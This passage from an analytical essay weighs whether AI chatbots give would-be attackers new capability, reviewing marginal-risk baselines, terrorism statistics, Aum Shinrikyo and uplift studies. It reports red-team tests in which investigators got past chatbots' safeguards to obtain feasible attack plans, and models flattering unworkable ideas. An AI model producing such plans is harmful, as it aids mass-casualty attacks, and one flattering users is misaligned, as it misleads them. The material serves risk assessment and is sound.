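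That conclusion is partly right. A model can't have raised the score of someone who got zero with it, whatever he would have managed with a search engine, so the typical participant got no uplift on this task. But the person who scored 56 is the kind of case that matters under the new-actor test, and without an internet-only group nobody can say whether that person would have done as well without the model. One person in ten is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The trial gives weak evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, and hardly any about how many people could reach a given score with either model but not with the internet alone.

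A written test in the same report shows the effect of the baseline more clearly. On questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, about twice the score of the median human expert, who answered questions from his or her own field and scored below 31 per cent. But the four next-best open models all scored between 60 and 61 per cent, so Beam added almost nothing compared with them. The "Limited" rating is based on the second kind of comparison.

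Four months earlier, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was treating all three models in its new family as High for biological and chemical risk. These models may be far more dangerous than Beam, but the labels don't establish that. OpenAI asks what a model adds to the tools of 2021, and sometimes assigns the higher level as a precaution, whereas Reflection asks what a model adds to other open models of 2026. The same model could therefore be High by OpenAI's method and Limited by Reflection's.

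### How small steps add up

Suppose that ten releases in a row each add 10 per cent to the risk over the one before. Compared with its predecessor, every one of them looks marginal. Together they give

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

so after the tenth release the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A company that refused to go more than 50 per cent above the starting level would stop at the fifth release, where the risk reaches 1.6 times the original. A company that looks back only one release never stops. Nor do all ten releases have to be its own. If several developers take turns, each measuring itself against the riskiest model on the market, ten steps could pass quickly.

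*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the danger that each model may appear to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. Such small increases are also very hard to measure. A trial would need roughly 6,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 20 to 22 per cent. A trial with ten people in each group would almost always miss that rise, and the developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

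How bad such drift is depends on where it starts, which a moving baseline doesn't reveal.

Fixed baselines also have problems. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial, or find many volunteers who have never picked up habits from a chatbot. Once every capable model is well above the baseline, it no longer separates them. For example, OpenAI put even its cheapest GPT-5.6 model at the High level. Comparing two current models with each other is plainly a better way to decide which one to worry about more.

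### If an equal model is already public

Those who defend the moving baseline point out that withholding a model prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get one that is just as good. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, refusing to release another protects nobody, while legitimate users lose something useful and the cautious company loses business. This is a good argument about a single release, and it is strongest when the public model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. The argument is much weaker when the public model is a rival's closed one, since the rival could tighten its safeguards next month, and the company that relaxed its own would then have the weaker safeguards.

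Even then, Williams and colleagues write, misuse risk stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's model well when it struggles to judge its own, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The more serious reply is that every developer can use the argument at once. If two companies publish equal models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because the other would still be available. Yet if neither had published, attackers would have had neither model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Every mine owner can claim that the worker would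 have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold each of them liable.

The least careful developer then sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does limit this, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not undercut each other. But a third company that had made no promise could still lead both to weaken their safeguards little by little. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

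The moving baseline is therefore a reasonable guide to what one more release would change, but measuring what AI has already changed for attackers requires a comparison with the help people had before chatbots. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say which baseline they use and prepare to bring the total risk down. Developers could also report results against both baselines. To do that, Reflection would have needed a third group of participants with a search engine and no model, and many more people in all three groups.

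## The argument that attackers already have enough means

The help people had before chatbots went well beyond search engines and textbooks. They could also buy a gun or rent a truck. Many sceptics about AI's importance for terrorism start from this fact. They seldom set out the argument step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Simple means of killing many people are already within reach.
2. Attackers rarely use even these to the full.
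3. So a lack of knowledge about means is not what keeps the number of deaths down.
4. So giving attackers more knowledge adds little.

The argument's conclusion is that AI's help differs at most in degree from the help attackers already had. If the premises are true, arithmetic supports this, because an attacker's overall chance of success is the chance of knowing enough multiplied by the chance of succeeding at everything else. If nine in ten would-be attackers already know enough for a simple attack, perfect advice can raise their overall chance of success by a factor of at most about 1.1.

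### What attackers have and how they use it

In 2016 a gunman in Orlando killed 49 people. Bergen points out that the gunman had no training from any terrorist group, yet killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to one of the American government's leading biological weapons researchers. On New Year's Day 2025 a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. These cases show that an untrained person can kill dozens, but two or three cases can't establish that amateurs with ordinary weapons are generally deadlier than experts with exotic ones. Some of the 2001 letters also announced what they contained, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

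Few terrorist attacks kill many people. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 2,944 attacks in 2025, which killed 5,582 people, fewer than two per attack. Only one attack killed more than 100 people, compared with five the year before. In Western countries, where almost any adult can get a car, terrorists killed 57 people that year. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found a similar pattern in more than 28,000 attacks since 1968. Only 10,878 of them, under 40 per cent, injured or killed anyone, and those that killed someone killed 4.35 people on average.

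These numbers overstate how far attackers fall short, because the database covers any violent act meant to create fear for political purposes. Many bombers, for example, have phoned in a warning first. Nobody knows how many of the 28,000 attacks were carried out by people who wanted to kill as many people as they could.

Policing is also part of the reason attackers rarely use simple means to the full. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that security services in the West intercepted 97 per cent of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025, and 68 per cent of plots involving only adults. The pattern has several causes, and the argument that attackers already have enough means holds only if ignorance is a minor one.

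### Why terrorists keep to what works

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian's brief for CSIS. They explain this by the damage that failure does to a group. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce time and money and embarrasses the group, and a mistake can expose the whole network to the police. Testing a new method also requires more people and more purchases, and creates more chances of discovery. Most groups are short of money and divided into factions, and few have elite scientists. A group considering investing in a complicated AI system has to compare it with methods that already work.

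Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI's contribution to attack planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". They predict that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent, but that sophisticated attacks will not become much more common.

This is good evidence that most terrorists won't rush to adopt exotic weapons, but much weaker evidence that they will ignore chatbots, since a cautious group can ask a chatbot about the guns and bombs it has always used. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin list what terrorists look for in a technology, such as low cost, easy access and simplicity, and accept that chatbots do well on all three. So we should expect cautious terrorists to use AI widely for familiar kinds of attack. That would be more of the help they already had, though the increase may not be small.

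Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, reach a similar view from the history of the Islamic State. Groups like it tend to adopt a technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, gradual refinement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the security services. In the Islamic State, fighters and supporters usually try a tool before the leadership endorses it. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases worse but the likelier ones only moderately more severe, although they add that small gains in efficiency can build up over time.

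Their account of the battle of Mosul, which ended in 2017, poses a problem for the sceptics. During the battle, the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became cruder and less lethal, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. The group still had plenty of people willing to use the bombs, so in this case a loss of knowledge reduced the death toll.

The other episode concerns drones. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism scholar whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admitted that he and many other analysts had dismissed early warnings about them. The analysts had imagined terrorists using large military drones like those the United States used, and assumed that American air power would deal with them. The Islamic State adapted small commercial drones instead. Someone who imagines only AI-designed superweapons, and rightly finds them unlikely, could likewise dismiss warnings about simpler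 uses of AI.

### Dynamite, aviation and television

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin place AI in the history of terrorists' use of technology and conclude that terrorists take up new means of communication early but tend to attack with whatever is cheap, easy and at hand. Modern terrorism began in the second half of the nineteenth century, partly because dynamite, invented in 1867, arrived at about the same time as the telegraph and fast printing presses. In the 1960s the growth of commercial aviation gave terrorists spectacular targets, and television gave them an audience. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda might launch a cyber attack on the United States. Nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyber attack to a terrorist organisation with confidence, and meanwhile terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles.

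Dynamite does not fit this pattern well, because it was a new way of attacking and terrorists did adopt it. It is therefore worth checking against the four tests.

Dynamite probably fails the new-outcome test, because gunpowder could already destroy a building and kill everyone inside, as the plotters against the English Parliament intended in 1605. The result of the new-actor test is mixed. Dynamite gave a single person a destructive force that had previously taken a group and much preparation, but a determined group could have managed without it. It fails the jump test, because explosive power increased greatly while deaths rose fairly little. Most anarchist bombings of the late nineteenth century killed a handful of people or nobody.

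Dynamite most clearly meets the test of requiring new defences. When Irish republicans bombed British cities in the 1880s, the Metropolitan Police created a special branch to deal with them, and in 1883 Parliament rushed through a new law on explosives because the existing controls had not been enough.

So a technology can change the nature of policing while barely affecting the number of deaths. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because dynamite was a weapon and a chatbot is closer to the printed instructions that radicals passed around at the time.

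Aviation is a less reassuring precedent. For three decades after the 1960s, terrorists mostly used airliners to take hostages and win publicity, or blew up single aircraft. On 11 September 2001, 19 men used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people. As Byman and Subrahmanian observe, the attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in an unprecedented way. A sceptic can fairly say that this took no new technology, but anyone who had judged the danger from those three decades would have badly underestimated it, and chatbots have been in wide use for only four years.

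### Whether knowledge limits the toll

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that attackers don't fully use the means they have to the claim that more knowledge wouldn't help them. People may fail to use a weapon to its full effect because they don't want to, because the police stop them, or because they don't know how. We can't tell which from statistics on deaths per attack.

Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that knowledge matters a great deal even for conventional attacks. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), he compares the Boston Marathon and Oklahoma City bombings, whose death tolls he puts at 5 and 168. He also compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics,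 and AI can assist with all three.

He chose the pairs for their contrast, but they also differ in other ways. The Oklahoma City bombers had served in the army. In Paris, several teams backed by an organisation attacked at once, while San Bernardino had only two attackers. A chatbot can't provide military experience or more attackers. Still, his examples refute the claim that attackers already know everything they could use.

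Byman and Subrahmanian say that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or logistical incompetence. They take this as a limit on what AI can do. They are surely right about stress, but good advice can partly make up for inexperience and bad logistics.

The sceptics would do better to make the weaker claim that ignorance explains only a small part of the shortfall. That seems plausible, if only because so few people want to commit mass murder. But it also supports a weaker conclusion. If AI had made every terrorist attack in 2025 deadlier by 10 per cent and changed nothing else, about 560 more people would have died, even though the difference would be one of degree. That is ten times as many people as terrorists killed in the West that year.

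### Aum Shinrikyo

Simple means do not satisfy every attacker. The cult Aum Shinrikyo bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, but it also spent years and millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons because its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of these programmes. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and the researchers interviewed or wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, draws on its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

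Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. Bergen puts its donations at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its senior members included a medical doctor and the virologist who ran the biological programme. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for, and about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the killings.

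The cult turned to mass murder after a parliamentary election in 1990, in which it spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. It attempted biological attacks that year but harmed nobody. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its facilities. It started again in 1992, failed again, and made further attempts in 1993. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made did not fall ill. Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

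The chemical programme did kill people, on several occasions. Its worst attack, in Tokyo in 1995, injured more than 5,500 people, by Zanders's count in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, and killed 14. The gunman in Orlando killed more than three times as many people on his own.

Sceptics conclude that if a rich organisation with trained scientists couldn't carry out a successful biological attack in five years, a lone amateur with a chatbot won't either. They can also cite Bleek, who judges that the cult faced several separate obstacles, so that if it had overcome one, another would probably have stopped it. When several steps each have a very low chance of success, help with only one of them barely raises the chance of a successful attack.

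People who worry about AI cite the same failure. RAND (2024) attributes it to the cult's lack of understanding of the organism it was working with, and a knowledgeable adviser can offer that understanding. Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was hard, and that later groups may be less inept. He also stresses the cult's persistence, and advice is more useful to a group that keeps trying than to someone who gives up after one attempt.

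Whether AI would have helped Aum depends on what the cult lacked. Among other things, it lacked judgement and tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can convey only to some extent. Members travelled to Serbia to look through Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that causes earthquakes, and the cult took an interest in mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. It is hard to say whether better advice would have helped much, because members were so bad at telling a workable plan from a fantasy.

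Aum shows that money and a general scientific education were not enough in the 1990s, but it is a single, very strange case. Bleek finds grounds in it for "both comfort and concern", which seems right.

### The limits of guns and bombs

The argument that attackers already have enough means is strongest for attacks that kill dozens. With conventional weapons, killing more people generally takes more attackers, more weapons or more preparation. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that the deadliest attack of 2023, Hamas's assault on Israel, killed over 1,100 people. Thousands of armed men took part. Deaths from an infectious disease are not limited in this way, because the disease can go on killing after the attacker has stopped.

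Past averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among those that killed at least ten people, the number of attacks falls with their size roughly as a power law:

share of attacks that kill at least x people ∝ x^(−1.4)

Under this rule, attacks that kill at least 100 people make up about 4 per cent of attacks that kill at least ten, but cause about 40 per cent of the deaths from those attacks. The average attack is therefore a poor guide to where most of the danger lies.

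Clauset and Woodard then removed the 2001 attack on New York from the data, fitted several curves to the rest, and calculated the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the curve, even though the next deadliest attack, a set of truck bombings in Iraq, had killed only about 500 people. Data from before September 2001 gave a similar result, so even in 2000 the lack of a precedent was not a good reason to dismiss the possibility of an attack of that size.

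The same research also gives the sceptics some support. Attacks with unconventional weapons are more likely to be very large than attacks with guns or explosives, but terrorists have used such weapons so rarely that explosives contribute the most to the estimated risk of another attack on the scale of September 11. Clauset and Woodard also assume that the process behind terrorism doesn't change over time, though they name technology as one thing that could change it. If AI does change it, their curves can't show by how much.

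Sceptics can also point to a long record of failed predictions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. This did not happen. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and for a time ruled more people than live in New York City, but according to Bergen it never built an effective programme for such weapons.

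Bergen draws a different conclusion from this history. He thinks terrorists failed because the barriers were so high, and that AI may lower them. If so, the record of failure is a weaker guide to the future than it seems. He takes the present warnings more seriously than those before the Iraq war because they come from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians. This is a weak reason, since company heads also have an interest in making their products seem powerful, but his point about barriers doesn't depend on it.

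Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reply that worrying about hypothetical catastrophes itself does harm. It takes money and attention away from likelier threats, and alarm can keep building until governments act rashly. They give the example of the invasion of Iraq, where the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a large part of the case for invading. These harms are a good reason to demand evidence before acting, but they have no bearing on whether AI makes very large attacks more feasible.

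Byman and Subrahmanian don't take their own argument that far. They think most terrorist groups would avoid a large biological attack because it could kill their own supporters and would be hard to control. But they make an exception for cults and people who simply hate society, and write that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance".

### Available to whom?

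Sceptics who say that the means are available sometimes mean that anyone can use them and sometimes only that nobody has hidden them. In the first sense, cars are available almost everywhere, and semi-automatic rifles are available in much of the United States but not in Japan. A technical manual on the internet is available only in the second sense to a reader who can't understand it.

Byman and Subrahmanian say that much of the information AI offers attackers is already online, and that AI mainly organises it and fits it to the user. This describes a difference of degree. But they also say that AI lets less-trained people do things that were once reserved for experts. If that holds for tasks that an untrained person could not otherwise have done with realistic effort, it comes close to describing what the new-actor test requires.

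Past attacks suggest who could use the available means. In 2006 Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 terrorists responsible for five major attacks, including those of September 2001. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. This pattern would fit if large attacks took more education than most people have, though educated men may simply be more likely to rise to the top of such groups. The terrorists with technical training still chose bombs and hijacked aircraft.

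The sceptics' best reply is that someone who can't follow a weapons manual can still drive a car into a crowd. AI makes little newly possible for a person who would be satisfied with that. But the reply fails for anyone who, like Asahara, has conventional weapons and wants something much worse.

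## The argument from expert knowledge on demand

Someone who wants to do more harm than a car or a gun allows, and who can't follow the technical literature, needs a teacher. People who think AI offers a new kind of help say that it can be that teacher. They can accept that the facts were always available, because their argument doesn't depend on secret information:

1. What novices lack is mostly not facts. They can't tell which facts matter, what order to use them in, where they have gone wrong, or how a general answer applies to their own problem.
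2. Experts used to supply these things.
3. Experts willing to help were scarce and costly, and one who became suspicious of a pupil was likely to report him.
4. AI supplies the same things cheaply and privately.
5. So a barrier that kept novices out has fallen.

The conclusion is only that one barrier has fallen, and attacks could still fail for other reasons. Whether AI's help passes the new-actor test depends on whether the people it gets past this barrier can do everything else an attack requires.

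Götting had the first premise in mind when he told Transformer there was a "stark qualitative difference" between asking a model and searching for the pieces yourself. He added that the searcher would probably fail, which experiments can test. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, compares such novices to "vibe coders", people who know little about programming but can now build an app by describing it to a model.

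A good teacher also raises things that the pupil didn't know to ask about. David Relman, a microbiologist who advises the American government on biosecurity, tested a chatbot for a large AI company. According to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), it gave him tactical ideas that he hadn't thought to ask for. As an expert, Relman could recognise which ideas were good, but a novice might not be able to.

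### An expert with no hands

Suppose you are rebuilding the gearbox of an old car and can phone an expert who will answer any question at any hour, for almost nothing, but can't come and do any of the work. He tells you which ten pages of the manual matter and which part to remove first. When a part won't come loose, he asks what you have tried and suggests something else. With this help, a patient amateur might well finish a job that he would have abandoned with only the manual.

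Now suppose you want to play a violin concerto. The same expert can save you some wasted effort by telling you what to practise and why you sound bad, but you will still need years of practice.

People who disagree about AI often seem to be imagining different tasks. An expert on the telephone could be decisive if a mass-casualty attack is like the gearbox, but only a modest help if it is like the violin. Most large projects include steps of both kinds, and one violin-like step is enough to stop a novice.

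An expert on the telephone is also limited to what the caller tells him, and a beginner may not mention an odd noise because he doesn't realise it matters. Models that accept photographs have reduced this problem, but the user still has to know what to photograph.

The third premise needs some care, because experts themselves are not scarce. American universities alone produce thousands of new biologists every year. But few experts would knowingly help a murderer, and each of those could coach only a few pupils, while a model without effective safeguards could coach any number at once. This is probably the largest difference between a model and a corrupt expert, and it affects how many people get help rather than the quality of the help.

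### The studies of 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who could use an AI model with people who had only the internet. Both used models that are long out of date.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study in which the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a hypothetical attack. According to AI CERTs, a training company, each team had three people and up to 80 hours, and judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Plans from teams with an AI model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams with only the internet. No team produced a workable plan.

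RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because its results depended heavily on who was in each team. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, and the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* draws attention to it. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to the researchers' stronger statement that language models "do not increase the risk", which he thought might overstate the result because the study covered only planning. Mouton himself warned, in remarks that DailyAI quoted, that later models might close the knowledge gap.

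The other study is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, and specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

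GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI gave only the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so these results don't show that experts gain more than students.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which is closer than an average to what the new-actor test requires. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. With only 25 people in each group, a study will miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. OpenAI said it had too few participants to detect anything but very large effects. So the study can rule out a dramatic benefit from GPT-4 on these tasks, but not a moderate one.

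OpenAI's researchers looked at what participants had searched for and found that relevant information was easier to locate online than they had expected. This may be the study's most useful finding for sceptics. Götting describes a searcher who probably fails, but the people searching in this study did not do so badly.

### A fourfold gain from a low base

Anthropic reported a larger effect in May 2025. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it in the company's trials of bioweapons planning, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to add stronger safeguards. But company trials of this kind have sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

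*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest desk study since then. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data to their developers. They gave eight sets of difficult problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading AI models from 2025. The others could use the internet but not the AI answers that search engines now provide.

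The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives some of the average scores, in per cent.

| Tasks | Novices with the internet | Novices with AI | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A biology coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | no figure |

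Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent.

The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and not the share of right answers. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. In odds, that is a change from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 5, which is roughly fourfold. As a plain ratio of scores it is

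U = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

and in absolute terms it is 12 percentage points. A novice with AI still got about five answers in six wrong.

Large ratios are much easier to achieve from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, makes this its main criticism and concludes that the novices' absolute competence remained low.

That is fair, but the scoring was also strict. On several sets, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake meant no credit. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four right about once in sixteen tries, and longer lists far less often. So the novices with only the internet may have done little better than guessing on the virology test. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the novices with AI still scored higher.

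A gain from a low base can also matter more when a project involves several problems. Suppose someone has to solve three such problems in a row, with one try at each, and his result on one doesn't affect his odds on the others. At 5 per cent accuracy he would solve all three once in 8,000 projects, and at 17 per cent about once in 200. His chance of success rises roughly fortyfold, though he would still nearly always fail.

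The low base is less reassuring given how the models scored alone. On most question sets with available data, the best model alone beat the novices using models. On the molecular biology questions, for example, it scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice their score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which the novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model 21.1, though a few participants had found its questions online.

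By spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on the virology test without human help, according to The Economist's *Bio hazards* (2026). A person who copied the answers of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time would get three problems in a row right about once in five attempts. So the novices' 17 per cent reflects how people used the models of 2025, not a limit on what such help can do. The gap should narrow as people learn to use models better or leave more of the work to them.

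The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. A novice who uses AI to beat a hurried expert is still not an expert, and an expert with AI would probably have done better than either. The samples were also small. Only ten people, all from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice sets, although each answered many questions.

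*Novice Uplift?* attributes much of the difference between its results and those of earlier studies to the longer time it allowed, so critics could reply that the novices with AI simply had more time. But the novices with only the internet had the same time, and their scores hardly rose as the hours passed, while the scores of those with AI rose on most sets. Extra time seems to help mainly people who can ask for advice.

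AI gave no advantage on only one set, Long-Form Virology, where the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the model users lost their lead. If so, much of what AI does for a novice is selection, the first item in the argument's first premise, and a helpful librarian could have done the same. This evidence is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

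AI may also help people correct their mistakes. Participants with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error in their work, though the uncertainty range is 6 to 67 points. When asked what had helped most, however, only 12 per cent named error detection, while 35 per cent named explanations of concepts.

The study also bears on whether a model will teach willingly. Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting past safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger any. That seems right, so the figure is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone who openly asked for help with an attack.

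Scale AI points out that all the work took place on computers, and that anyone using the knowledge would still have to apply it in the real world. In a laboratory trial published the same month by the non-profit Active Site, AI gave novices no significant advantage on the main tasks.

### Hours instead of months

In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the American Congress, covertly tested whether four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators gave two of the chatbots a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario meant to cause economic harm. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged the plans feasible after consulting experts. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, but the investigators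 got past them every time.

GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but says the platforms could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

GAO had no control group attempting the same plans without AI, so the "weeks or months" are an estimate and the size of the saving is unknown. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tried each platform only once. Getting the plans also took some persistence. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO sent more than 300 prompts to one company's model. By that company's count, the model refused about a third of them and steered another third towards something less harmful. GAO says the time needed depends partly on the user's experience, and a less practised user might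 have given up. All four companies say they have improved their products since.

OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4 saved participants in its study no time. This doesn't contradict GAO, because each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, which left little time to save.

If GAO's estimate is roughly right, the time saved fails the new-outcome test, because GAO's point is that people could already have made such plans from existing information. Whether it passes the new-actor test depends on how long people are prepared to work. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the time a task takes by a factor of thirty. Cutting six weeks to a day and a half changes little for someone who would have spent the six weeks anyway, but it could be decisive for someone who loses interest after a weekend. Cutting ten years to four months could bring in people who would never have started. The same ratio can therefore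 be a difference of degree for one task and a difference in kind for another. The weeks or months in GAO's estimate are within the effort that some past attackers have made, so for determined people this looks like a difference of degree.

A large saving of time that produced a large rise in risk would not pass the jump test, because the gain in assistance would be large too. A small saving could pass if many people give up at about the same point. If most people tempted by an idea drop it after one evening, cutting the work from two evenings to one would let many more of them finish, while cutting it from twenty to ten would help almost none. Nobody has published data on when would-be attackers give up, so this remains speculation.

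The saving of time matters most for the new-defences test, because police often depend on having time to notice something. According to another GNET article, intelligence agencies have traditionally watched for visible signs, such as unusual purchases, and people who experiment in laboratories or universities leave traces that the authorities know how to detect. Someone who learns from a model can do the early part of this work privately and in less time. But he still has to buy things and carry out the plan, so this defence still exists, though it is weaker.

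Conversations with a company's chatbot aren't really private either. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). A library has no comparable way of noticing what its readers are planning. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true of chatbots that a company runs, though it is true of open-weight models on a person's own computer, where nobody else can see the questions.

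### Telling good advice from bad

The most serious objection to the argument is that a novice can get answers from a model but can't tell which ones are wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users who don't know enough about a field won't be able to evaluate a model's guidance, which can contain critical errors that only an expert would notice.

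There is good evidence of this problem. Joe Torres, who worked on the Active Site trial, told The Economist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who said they were 100 per cent sure of an answer were right only about 45 per cent of the time. For novices without AI, the figure was about 35 per cent, so AI did not create the overconfidence. But it made people more confident overall, and confident people are less likely to check their answers.

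A human expert will also tell a pupil when his idea is hopeless, which models often fail to do. Anthropic's evaluators found that when specialists proposed an unworkable idea, the company's model tended to encourage them and elaborate on it. Transformer reports that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices, partly through flattery and poor strategic judgement. Someone with a bad plan could therefore be worse off with a model that always agrees than with no expert help.

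The usual reply is that error rates are falling. The Economist reports Torres's impression that newer models are less likely than those in the trial to make one kind of plausible mistake. His impression covers only that kind of error, and he gave it before Active Site's follow-up trial had produced results. Still, models' scores on tests of practical biology have risen quickly, and it would be surprising if the rate of bad advice had stayed the same.

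How much this matters depends on how many pieces of advice a project needs. If a project involves 30 pieces of advice, any one of which would ruin it if wrong, and the user can't catch mistakes, the chance that he receives no ruinous advice is

(1 − e)³⁰

where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that chance is about 4 per cent. At 2 per cent, it is about 55 per cent. A fivefold fall in errors makes sound advice throughout about thirteen times as likely. The figures are invented, and real errors tend to cluster on the hardest questions, where improvement may be slowest. But they show why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection could be nearly decisive against the models of one year and much weaker against those of the next.

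Her objection also assumes that people have to understand advice to use it well. Patients who can't evaluate a surgeon's reasoning still benefit from surgery. They rely on the surgeon's record and sometimes get a second opinion. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that 83 per cent of those with AI tried to verify the models' answers. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But a second model is a poorer check than a second surgeon if both models were trained on the same texts and make the same mistakes.

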